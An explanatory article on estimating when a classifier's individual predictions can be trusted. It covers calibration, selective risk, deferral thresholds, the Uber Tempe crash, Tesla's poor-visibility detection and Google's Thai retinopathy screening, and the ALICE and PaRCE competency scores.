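# Competency estimation for classifiers: judging when a prediction can be trusted, and explaining why it cannot

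## What competency on a single input means and how it is measured

Competency estimation is the part of machine learning that deals with how reliable a classifier's individual predictions are. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole, or one of forty types for a road sign. It normally returns an answer for every input, including those it gets wrong. A competency estimate gives the probability that each answer is correct, so that a hospital or carmaker can treat doubtful answers differently from safe ones.

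C. K. Chow studied rejecting inputs in the 1950s for machines that read characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and the general relation between a system's errors and its rejections. Later researchers studied the problem under several names, including the reject option, selective classification and learning to defer. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) attributes the renewed interest to the growing number of applications.

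### From class probabilities to competency

A neural network classifier computes one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier picks the first class, and 0.84 is its softmax score, which is the simplest confidence score available and requires no extra computation. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) treats a full set of class probabilities, rather than a bare label, as the natural way to express uncertainty about a classification. But the softmax function produces positive numbers that sum to one from any raw scores, so it takes evidence to show that 0.84 means an 84% chance of being right.

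Average accuracy does not supply that evidence. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 950 right. It may have got 891 of 900 clear films right (99%) but only 59 of 100 blurred ones. The overall 95% is nearly irrelevant to a patient with a blurred film. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, makes the same point about software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Its average overlap with the correct tracing was 0.78 out of 1, but some tracings were almost perfect and others had errors serious enough to change a screening decision.

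Competency is the probability that a classifier's prediction is correct for a given input. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write it as Pr(h(x) = Y | X = x), where h(x) is the prediction on input x and Y is the true class. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, call this probability "confidence" and use "competence" for a broader version that can also count nearly correct predictions as successes. Their ALICE score is based on this broader version. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses competency under the heading of predictive uncertainty.

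Competency is a probability, even though any one prediction is either right or wrong, because the input may not contain enough information to determine which. Suppose that 70% of all the patients who could have exactly the same test results as this patient have the disease. A classifier that predicts "disease" then has a competency of 0.70 on this input, and one that predicts "healthy" has a competency of 0.30. Competency therefore depends on both the classifier and the input. Nobody can observe this hypothetical group of patients, so every competency figure in practice is an estimate.

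### Three sources of doubt

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, attribute uncertainty in a prediction to the data, the model and the mismatch between training inputs and new ones.

Data is ambiguous when the input does not determine the label. Rajendran and LeVine give the example of a classifier that sorts colours into red and blue and receives purple. More training examples of purple would not help, because some would be labelled "red" and others "blue".

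A poorly fitted model misclassifies inputs that a better model would get right. Hendrickx and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that can only separate two classes with a straight line, when the true boundary is curved. It makes mistakes near the bends however much data it has. A more flexible model could follow the curve, though it would usually need more data and computation. A suitable model with too few training examples also fits badly, but in that case more data helps.

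The remaining source is an unfamiliar input. If all the training images show cats or dogs, the classifier still labels a photograph of a horse as one or the other, because its probabilities have to sum to one over those two classes. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution, and inputs like the training data in-distribution. Less drastic cases include a broken sensor or a gradual change in the patients a clinic sees.

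Papers draw the borders between these sources differently. Hendrickx and colleagues group ambiguous data and an ill-suited model under "ambiguity", separate from "novelty". *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) counts poor coverage by the training data as model uncertainty, unless a method represents unfamiliarity separately. Many methods divide uncertainty into only two parts, aleatoric (from the data) and epistemic (from lack of knowledge). *Position* (2026) points out that the standard formula for this split assumes the chosen family of models can represent the process that produced the data. The straight-line classifier violates this assumption. Malinin and Gales observe that when softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities, those probabilities alone cannot show whether the input is ambiguous but of a familiar kind or far outside the training data.

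### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if its values match how often the predictions are right. Of predictions scored 0.80, about 80% should be correct, as Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) explain in *Beyond Overconfidence*. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

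Hekler and colleagues measured calibration error for six image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt, a newer model, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.038. Earlier research had mostly found networks overconfident, but the newer models tended to be underconfident. Temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides all the raw scores by one constant before the softmax step, reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016. The improvement did not carry over to badly corrupted images. At the heaviest level of corruption, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of EVA, another recent model, by 0.034.

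Calibration is measured over groups of predictions, so it can hide large differences between the inputs in a group. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every prediction a score of 0.95, but that score would be useless for finding the doubtful cases. The same problem can occur when scores vary. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) notes that predictions with equal confidence can still differ in their risk of error after calibration. For example, in a group of inputs with a score of 0.90, half might have a competency of 0.99 and the other half 0.81.

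To pick out doubtful cases, a score should tend to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. The common measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates other pairs of groups, such as familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

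A score can rank predictions well and still be badly calibrated. If someone halves every calibrated score, the scores no longer match how often the predictions are correct, but their order stays the same, and so does the choice of which predictions to keep first. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that rescaling scores without changing their order does not change accuracy on the kept predictions. Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of calibration with three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Temperature scaling, which can reorder predictions slightly when there are more than two classes, consistently improved calibration but did little to help the networks keep the right predictions. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped most, because averaging can change a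 prediction's rank.

Maganti also reports that temperature scaling did not improve the choice of which retinal pixels to hand over for review. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scaling hardly changed the calibration error, which stayed at 0.038 for one method and rose from 0.037 to 0.039 for the other.

### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose a system keeps only the predictions whose score reaches some threshold. Coverage is the share of predictions it keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The table lists ten invented predictions from the highest score to the lowest. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk from keeping that prediction and all those above it.

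| Score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 1 in 5 = 20% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 1 in 6 = 17% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 1 in 7 = 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2 in 8 = 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 2 in 9 = 22% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 3 in 10 = 30% |

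With a threshold of 0.90, the system keeps four predictions, all of them right, so coverage is 40% and selective risk is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 adds three more predictions, one of them wrong, which raises coverage to 70% and selective risk to 14%. With no threshold, the system makes three errors in ten predictions.

The last two columns give the points of the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. Here the curve stays at zero up to 40% coverage, jumps to 20% at the confident mistake, falls to 14% and then rises unevenly to 30%. With thousands of predictions the jumps would be smaller, and a useful score would give a curve that mostly rises from left to right. A perfect ranking would put all three mistakes last and keep the curve at zero up to 70% coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) plots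 this kind of curve for cervical smears, using the highest calibrated class probability as the score.

The same ten predictions have an average score of 0.80, but only 70% are right, so the classifier is overconfident by about ten percentage points. Of the 21 possible pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, the right one has the higher score in 17, so the AUROC is 0.81.

The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the plain average of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages. For the ten predictions in the table, that average is 0.128. The area depends on the classifier's error rate as well as on how well the score ranks the errors, so a classifier with many errors gets a large area even if its score ranks them perfectly. *When should we trust the annotation?*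 (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales the area so that 0 is the best possible order for that classifier and 1 is a random order. The best order of the ten predictions gives an area of 0.065 and a random order gives 0.30 on average, so the example scores 0.27 on this scale.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) questions whether the area is a sound summary, arguing that selective risk is unsuitable for averaging over thresholds. One reason for concern is that, in the example, a mistake in first place adds 0.29 to the area, while a mistake in last place adds 0.01.

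Jürgens and colleagues used their scale, on which lower is better, to compare scores on a hard task: identifying a molecule from its mass spectrum by ranking candidate molecules. Their group of five networks ranked the right molecule first only 13% of the time. The probability of the top candidate, which corresponds to the softmax score and takes little compute, came to 0.366 on the scale. A measure of total uncertainty did slightly better at 0.347, while disagreement among the five networks, a sign of epistemic uncertainty, did worse at 0.438. Distance from the training data came to about 0.98, almost as poor as a random order. Separating the sources of uncertainty therefore did not help in deciding which predictions to keep in this task.

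Any such figure depends on the data used to measure it. Four correct answers out of four do not establish a selective risk of zero, because a system with a true error rate of 53% would get all four right about one time in twenty. Jürgens and colleagues therefore choose the threshold on one half of their labelled test data, using a procedure that allows at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the true risk exceeds the target. The guarantee holds only if new inputs are of the same kind as the old ones. When they are not, the ranking itself can get worse. Rabanser and Papernot tested artificially corrupted photographs and a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital. Selective accuracy fell further below the ideal as the inputs moved further from the training data.

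### Where to put the threshold

If the costs of errors and review are known, they determine the competency threshold for keeping a prediction. Suppose an error costs 100 and a perfect reviewer costs 5 per case. With competency p, keeping the prediction costs 100 × (1 − p) on average. Review is cheaper when this exceeds 5, that is, when p is below 0.95. This is Chow's rule, which *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) states for a constant cost c as predicting only if one is 1 − c confident. In this example, c is the cost of review as a fraction of the cost of an error, or 0.05.

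Real reviewers make mistakes, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) identifies Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decider is always right. If the reviewer errs 2% of the time, sending a case to review has an expected cost of 7, made up of 5 for the reviewer's time and 0.02 × 100 = 2 for errors. The cut-off therefore falls to 0.93. A case with a competency of 0.94 would have gone to a perfect reviewer but now stays with the classifier, at an expected cost of 6. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a case should go to the expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert.

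The reviewer's 2%, like the classifier's 95%, is an average that may not hold for a particular scan. On a badly blurred scan, the reviewer might err 30% of the time, so review would cost 5 + 30 = 35. If the classifier's competency on that scan is 0.80, keeping its prediction costs only 20, so the scan should not go to the reviewer despite the low score. Reliability can also change over time, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) models the expert's chance of being right as dependent on both the input and the time.

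A system that abstains gives no prediction and incurs a fixed loss whatever happens to the case afterwards, whereas a system that defers hands the case to a particular person or model, whose errors count towards the loss. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) shows that the two objectives are the same when the recipient's loss is constant, and Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats abstention as deferral to a single expert with a constant loss. In general, deferral also requires an estimate of the recipient's competency, and some systems learn from past cases when to rely on the model and when to rely on the clinician.

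A cut-off derived from costs is a probability, so the score compared with it must be calibrated. Suppose a mistake costs 100 and a perfect review costs 5. If predictions with a score of 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, keeping one costs 15 on average, three times as much as reviewing it. The score does not have to be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cut-off of 0.80, the decision is the same whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. When the limit is workload, the score only needs to rank the predictions. A clinic that can review three scans in ten sends the three with the lowest scores for review.

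Errors in the probabilities can also differ from class to class. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that Chow's single threshold is not optimal in this case, and they propose one threshold per class. They tested this on optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell, England, with five types of land cover. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy for both of their classifiers at rejection rates of up to 20%. However, they set the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

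### What can follow a low score

The mildest response to a low score is to show the prediction with a warning flag. A system can also abstain, defer to a person or another model, gather more data (a second photograph, another blood test) or act cautiously, as when a robot slows down. The score alone gives little basis for choosing among these responses, because a blurred image and a sharp image from an unfamiliar camera can both score 0.60. For this reason, Malinin and Gales argue for separating the sources of doubt. Unfamiliar inputs, for example, are a reason to collect similar training data. Rajendran and LeVine estimate only whether the classifier is competent on an input, not why. An explanation adds to the score only if it points to something that changes what people do next. Someone told that the lower left of a photograph is out of focus can retake it, but retaking it is unlikely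 to help if the problem is that no training image came from this type of camera. Researchers can test whether an explanation changes decisions by giving one group the score alone and another the score with the explanation, then comparing what they decide.

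## How doubtful inputs were handled in automated driving and in Thai eye clinics

A system can handle doubtful inputs badly by acting on them anyway or by rejecting too many of them. In Arizona in 2018, an experimental Uber car continued at about 44 mph while its software repeatedly changed its classification of a person crossing the road ahead. In Thai eye clinics, nurses tested a Google classifier that rejected more than a fifth of their photographs, so some patients had to travel to a specialist.

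### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

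The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its label and tracking history, the record of where it had been. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
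|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
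| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | bicycle | delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new, stationary objects. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel with the traffic, beside the car and not across its path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

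The label "other" was the system's closest equivalent to "uncertain", yet it led to less caution than a firm label. The software gave unknown objects no expected direction of travel and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The repeated relabelling also indicated low competency, since at most one of the labels could be right, but the software did not take this into account when planning how to drive.

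Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. When the label first changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 50 metres away, so the car still had room to stop. By the time the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. These distances are calculated from the NTSB's figures.

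Uber had also built in a delay for cases where avoiding a collision required braking beyond the limits. The system held off for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That was a real risk, but at this speed the car travelled about 19 metres in one second. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

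The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies. About six seconds before impact, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and she looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, so the software's handling of doubt was only part of what went wrong.

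The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have compensated, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This suggests that even late braking can save a life, although the results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

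After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only reduce the severity of a collision, not prevent it. It also made Volvo's safety systems available while its own system was driving. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber made this estimate itself, and it already knew the details of the crash when it revised the software.

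### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has a check for doubtful camera input, but US regulators are investigating whether it works. FSD is a driver assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive and step in when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added a "degradation detection" system through a software update. This system is meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust have impaired the cameras, and to warn the driver. It assesses the overall quality of the camera input and does not estimate the competency of each label.

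The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crash reports. By March 18, 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

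Nine crashes cannot show how often the detector fails. Investigators started from collisions, so a driver who received a timely warning and took over would probably not appear in their data. But NHTSA believes its count may be incomplete, because Tesla described limitations in its internal data and labelling that prevented the company from identifying all such crashes consistently.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the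 effect of glare.

NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis, the step that typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The opening notice from NHTSA (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency is assessing whether the system can detect poor visibility and alert the driver early enough to respond, as Strong reported in *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*.

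In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by August 12. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 relayed the details from Electrek in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). One request concerns an internal Tesla file called "Radar Saves Us", along with related messages, test records and data. Some people at Tesla may have thought radar was needed, but the file's title alone does not establish that. NHTSA is also examining Tesla's 2024 decision to change the warning from red to yellow and remove its sound. Without sound, the warning is easier to miss, particularly for a driver looking away from the screen.

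The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026. The most recent account, 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site, describes it as continuing and mentions no recall.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists elsewhere. Google had developed a classifier that detected signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

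Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the classifier in 11 clinics. The researchers visited regularly over eight months, watched eye screenings and interviewed the nurses. Before the classifier arrived, nurses typically sent images that looked normal to them in batches covering several weeks, and received answers one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but did not know how to grade its severity. An immediate and reliable answer would therefore have been an improvement.

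Google had designed the system to give no result for images below a certain quality, a reasonable precaution because blur and dark areas can hide the features a diagnosis depends on. But Google had trained the classifier on high-quality scans, while the nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

The share of patients affected could have been higher than the share of images refused. If each patient had one photograph taken per eye, and one refused image was enough to delay a patient, refusing a fifth of images would have delayed between a fifth and two-fifths of patients. The lower figure assumes that whenever one of a patient's images was refused, the other was too, and the higher figure assumes that this never happened.

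When the system refused an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the image showed no disease and the trip was unnecessary. They sometimes wasted time retaking or editing images. Knowing whether a dark room or a cataract had spoiled the image might have saved some of this effort, but the study did not test such explanations.

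Slow internet connections caused further delays because the clinics had to upload each image for analysis. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. When the classifier did give an answer, it helped nurses identify positive cases immediately and refer those patients sooner.

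The nurses may have been right about many of the refused images, but treating all of those patients as healthy would have been unsafe. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening had produced ungradable images. At the next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it and 28.4% still had ungradable images. These patients were newly diagnosed with diabetes and their average age was 72, so the percentages may not apply in Thailand.

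Google's researchers changed the procedure during the study, as Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, and the system stopped referring those patients automatically. This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work. The change affected only what happened after the classifier rejected an image as ungradable, so it helped without making the classifier better at reading poor photographs.

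### Later trials and deployments

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger trial of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The classifier caught 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a safety measure. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without the condition. The trial finished screening in March 2020, before Beede and colleagues published their findings, so it probably reflects similar working conditions and not a redesigned system.

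The system still rejected images often in this trial, turning down 8% to 39% of them for poor quality, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. The clinics referred 31.5% of all patients, but that figure combines people with signs of disease, people with poor eyesight and people with ungradable images, so it does not measure how many patients travelled only because of a bad photograph.

Accuracy close to that of specialists does not show that such a system improves care. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) described several expected benefits as "implied but unproven", including that the classifier would judge ungradable images more objectively than health workers under time pressure. They also noted that retina specialists checked the images in the trial, whereas the graders in Thailand's national programme are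 not retina specialists. Any result that depended on the specialists' expertise may not hold in that programme.

Google has since expanded the programme. HIT Consultant reports that Google and its partners in India and Thailand aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years, and that the Thai health ministry is working with Google to introduce the model in public hospitals. The model has already screened more than 600,000 people, according to The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening*. The number of screenings is not enough to determine how many people left without a result.

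Studies in England have evaluated a different arrangement, in which software screens the photographs first and human graders check every positive case and some of the negatives. A false alarm then takes up a grader's time, but the patient need not travel. The graders' workload can still be large. When researchers tested eight commercial systems on about 200,000 screening visits in North East London, the systems flagged between 23% and 74% of visits as positive, Retinal Physician reports. Used nationally, the best system would remove about 77% of visits from the graders' queue and the worst only 26%.

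### Threshold, recipient and fallback

A doubt signal needs a threshold that triggers a response, a recipient who can act in time, and a safe fallback in case the recipient does not. Uber's car had all three for leaving its mapped area. An alert sounded before the system disengaged, and if the operator did not respond, a second alert sounded and the car gradually slowed down. NTSB investigators found that the operator had responded to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

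Uber had no such procedure for an object whose label kept changing. The lidar first detected an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact. If an alert had sounded then and the operator had again taken three seconds to respond, she would have had about two seconds and 40 metres left. The car needed about 22 metres to stop under full braking. But an alert for every unknown object would probably sound so often on a busy street that operators would start to ignore it. Slowing down slightly is a less disruptive response to moderate doubt, and it does not depend on the operator's attention.

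In the Thai clinics, the image-quality threshold was too strict when a refusal meant a day's travel for a patient who could not easily miss work. Chow's rule calls for fewer refusals when each one is more burdensome. Once specialists reviewed the refused images themselves, a refusal was much less of a burden, so the same threshold did less harm.

A referral is a safe fallback only if the patient gets examined. Retinal Physician describes a randomized trial of AI eye screening among young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI exam on the spot completed it, while only 22% of those given a standard referral to an eye-care provider completed an exam.

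## PaRCE, a competency score for image classifiers

PaRCE (probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation) is a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that an image classifier's answer is right. It multiplies the softmax score by an estimate of how familiar the image is, so an image unlike the training data gets a low PaRCE score even if the softmax score is high. Pohland and Tomlin (2024) developed it in *PaRCE* for robots that steer by camera. The idea comes from ALICE, a score Rajendran and LeVine published in 2019.

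### ALICE

Ordinary competency counts a prediction as either right or wrong. Rajendran and LeVine wanted a definition that users could adapt to what they consider good enough. The user chooses an error function E, which measures how far the classifier's output is from the truth, and a tolerance δ (delta). The classifier's δ-competence on an input x is the probability that the error stays below the tolerance:

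P(E(truth, output) < δ | x)

The user can also set a risk threshold ε (epsilon). The classifier is then "δ-ε competent" on x if this probability is greater than ε.

If E is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, any δ between 0 and 1 gives ordinary competency. A plant identification app that shows five candidates could instead count an output as correct whenever the true species is among the five. A stricter choice of E is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true class. With a tolerance of 0.2, the true class must get a probability above about 82%, so a classifier that gives it 60% is correct but not competent.

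ALICE combines three ingredients:

- The probability that the input is in-distribution. ALICE takes the numbers a neural network computes in its last layer but one, and fits a multidimensional bell curve to the training inputs the network assigns to each class. It measures how far the new input is from the centre of each curve, using the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the curve being wider in some directions than in others. It then finds the share of training inputs that are even farther away, and uses the largest share for any class.
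- The probability of each class if the input is in-distribution. This comes from a separate, simpler classifier, usually a logistic regression, fitted to the same internal numbers.
- A check for each class of whether the original classifier's output would be within the tolerance if that class were the true one. The result is 1 or 0.

The score adds up the probabilities of the classes that pass the check and multiplies the total by the probability that the input is in-distribution. With D standing for "x is in-distribution", the formula is:

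ALICE score = P(D | x) × Σ P(c | x, D), summed over the classes c for which E(c, output) < δ

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", the separate classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.80, and the in-distribution probability is 0.95. If only the exact class counts as correct, the score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If the user accepts either of the top two classes, and "dog" is second with a probability of 0.15, the score rises to 0.95 × (0.80 + 0.15) ≈ 0.90.

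The formula assumes that the classifier is never competent on an out-of-distribution input. Rajendran and LeVine made this cautious assumption because training data cannot show how a classifier will perform on inputs unlike it.

ALICE was tested mainly by average precision, which reaches 1 when every competent prediction ranks above every incompetent one. In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, was shown a mix of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers. When 90% of the test images were house numbers, ALICE had an average precision of 0.868 at picking out the familiar images, compared with 0.458 for softmax. Without its in-distribution term, ALICE scored 0.100, which is what a random order would give.

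ALICE's largest gains are less impressive because they were on very poor classifiers. One classifier identified only 14.7% of handwritten digits correctly. ALICE ranked its right and wrong answers with an average precision of 0.983, compared with 0.142 for softmax. But a logistic regression, the kind of model ALICE uses as its separate classifier, got 94.6% of the same digits right. A second classifier that good can easily find the first one's mistakes, but anyone who had it would use it instead of the first. ALICE's advantage was smaller for a network that got 53.6% of CIFAR-100 right, with an average precision of 0.871 compared with 0.803 for softmax.

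To check calibration, Rajendran and LeVine also sorted predictions into ten groups by ALICE score and compared each group's scores with the share of its predictions that were competent. The scores matched these shares fairly well at several stages of training and for several error functions.

### From ALICE to PaRCE

Two months before PaRCE, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) used a simplified form of ALICE in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*. They counted answers only as right or wrong and kept the Mahalanobis distance as the measure of familiarity. They compared ways to find the parts of an image that lower competency. The most promising method used a network that tried to fill in missing parts of the image, and the parts it filled in badly were probably unfamiliar. PaRCE applies a similar idea to the whole image.

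Its derivation starts by splitting competency into two cases. Let X be the image and D the event that it is in-distribution:

competency = P(right | X, D) × P(D | X) + P(right | X, not D) × P(not D | X)

The last term depends on how well the classifier does on unfamiliar images, which is unknown. It cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

competency ≥ P(right | X, D) × P(D | X)

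For example, if an image has an 80% chance of being familiar and the classifier is right 90% of the time on familiar images like this one, the bound is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the classifier would also be right half the time when the image is unfamiliar, its true competency is 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82.

PaRCE uses the softmax score as the first factor. Pohland and Tomlin interpret the classifier's probabilities as applying only to familiar images, because it learned only from such images. The product is guaranteed to be a lower bound on competency only if the softmax score is accurate. If the classifier is overconfident, the product can exceed the true competency.

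The second factor comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. PaRCE's autoencoder is trained on the same images as the classifier, so it rebuilds similar images well and usually rebuilds other images less accurately. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one.

Some classes are harder to copy than others. A crater edge, for example, may have more detail than smooth ground. Pohland and Tomlin therefore run the autoencoder on held-out images, which are of the same kind as the training images but were not used in training. For each class c, they calculate the mean error μ_c and the standard deviation σ_c, and they assume that the errors follow a bell curve. The full score is:

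score(X) = p(ĉ) × Σ p(c) × [1 − Φ((ℓ(X) − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z)], summed over all classes c

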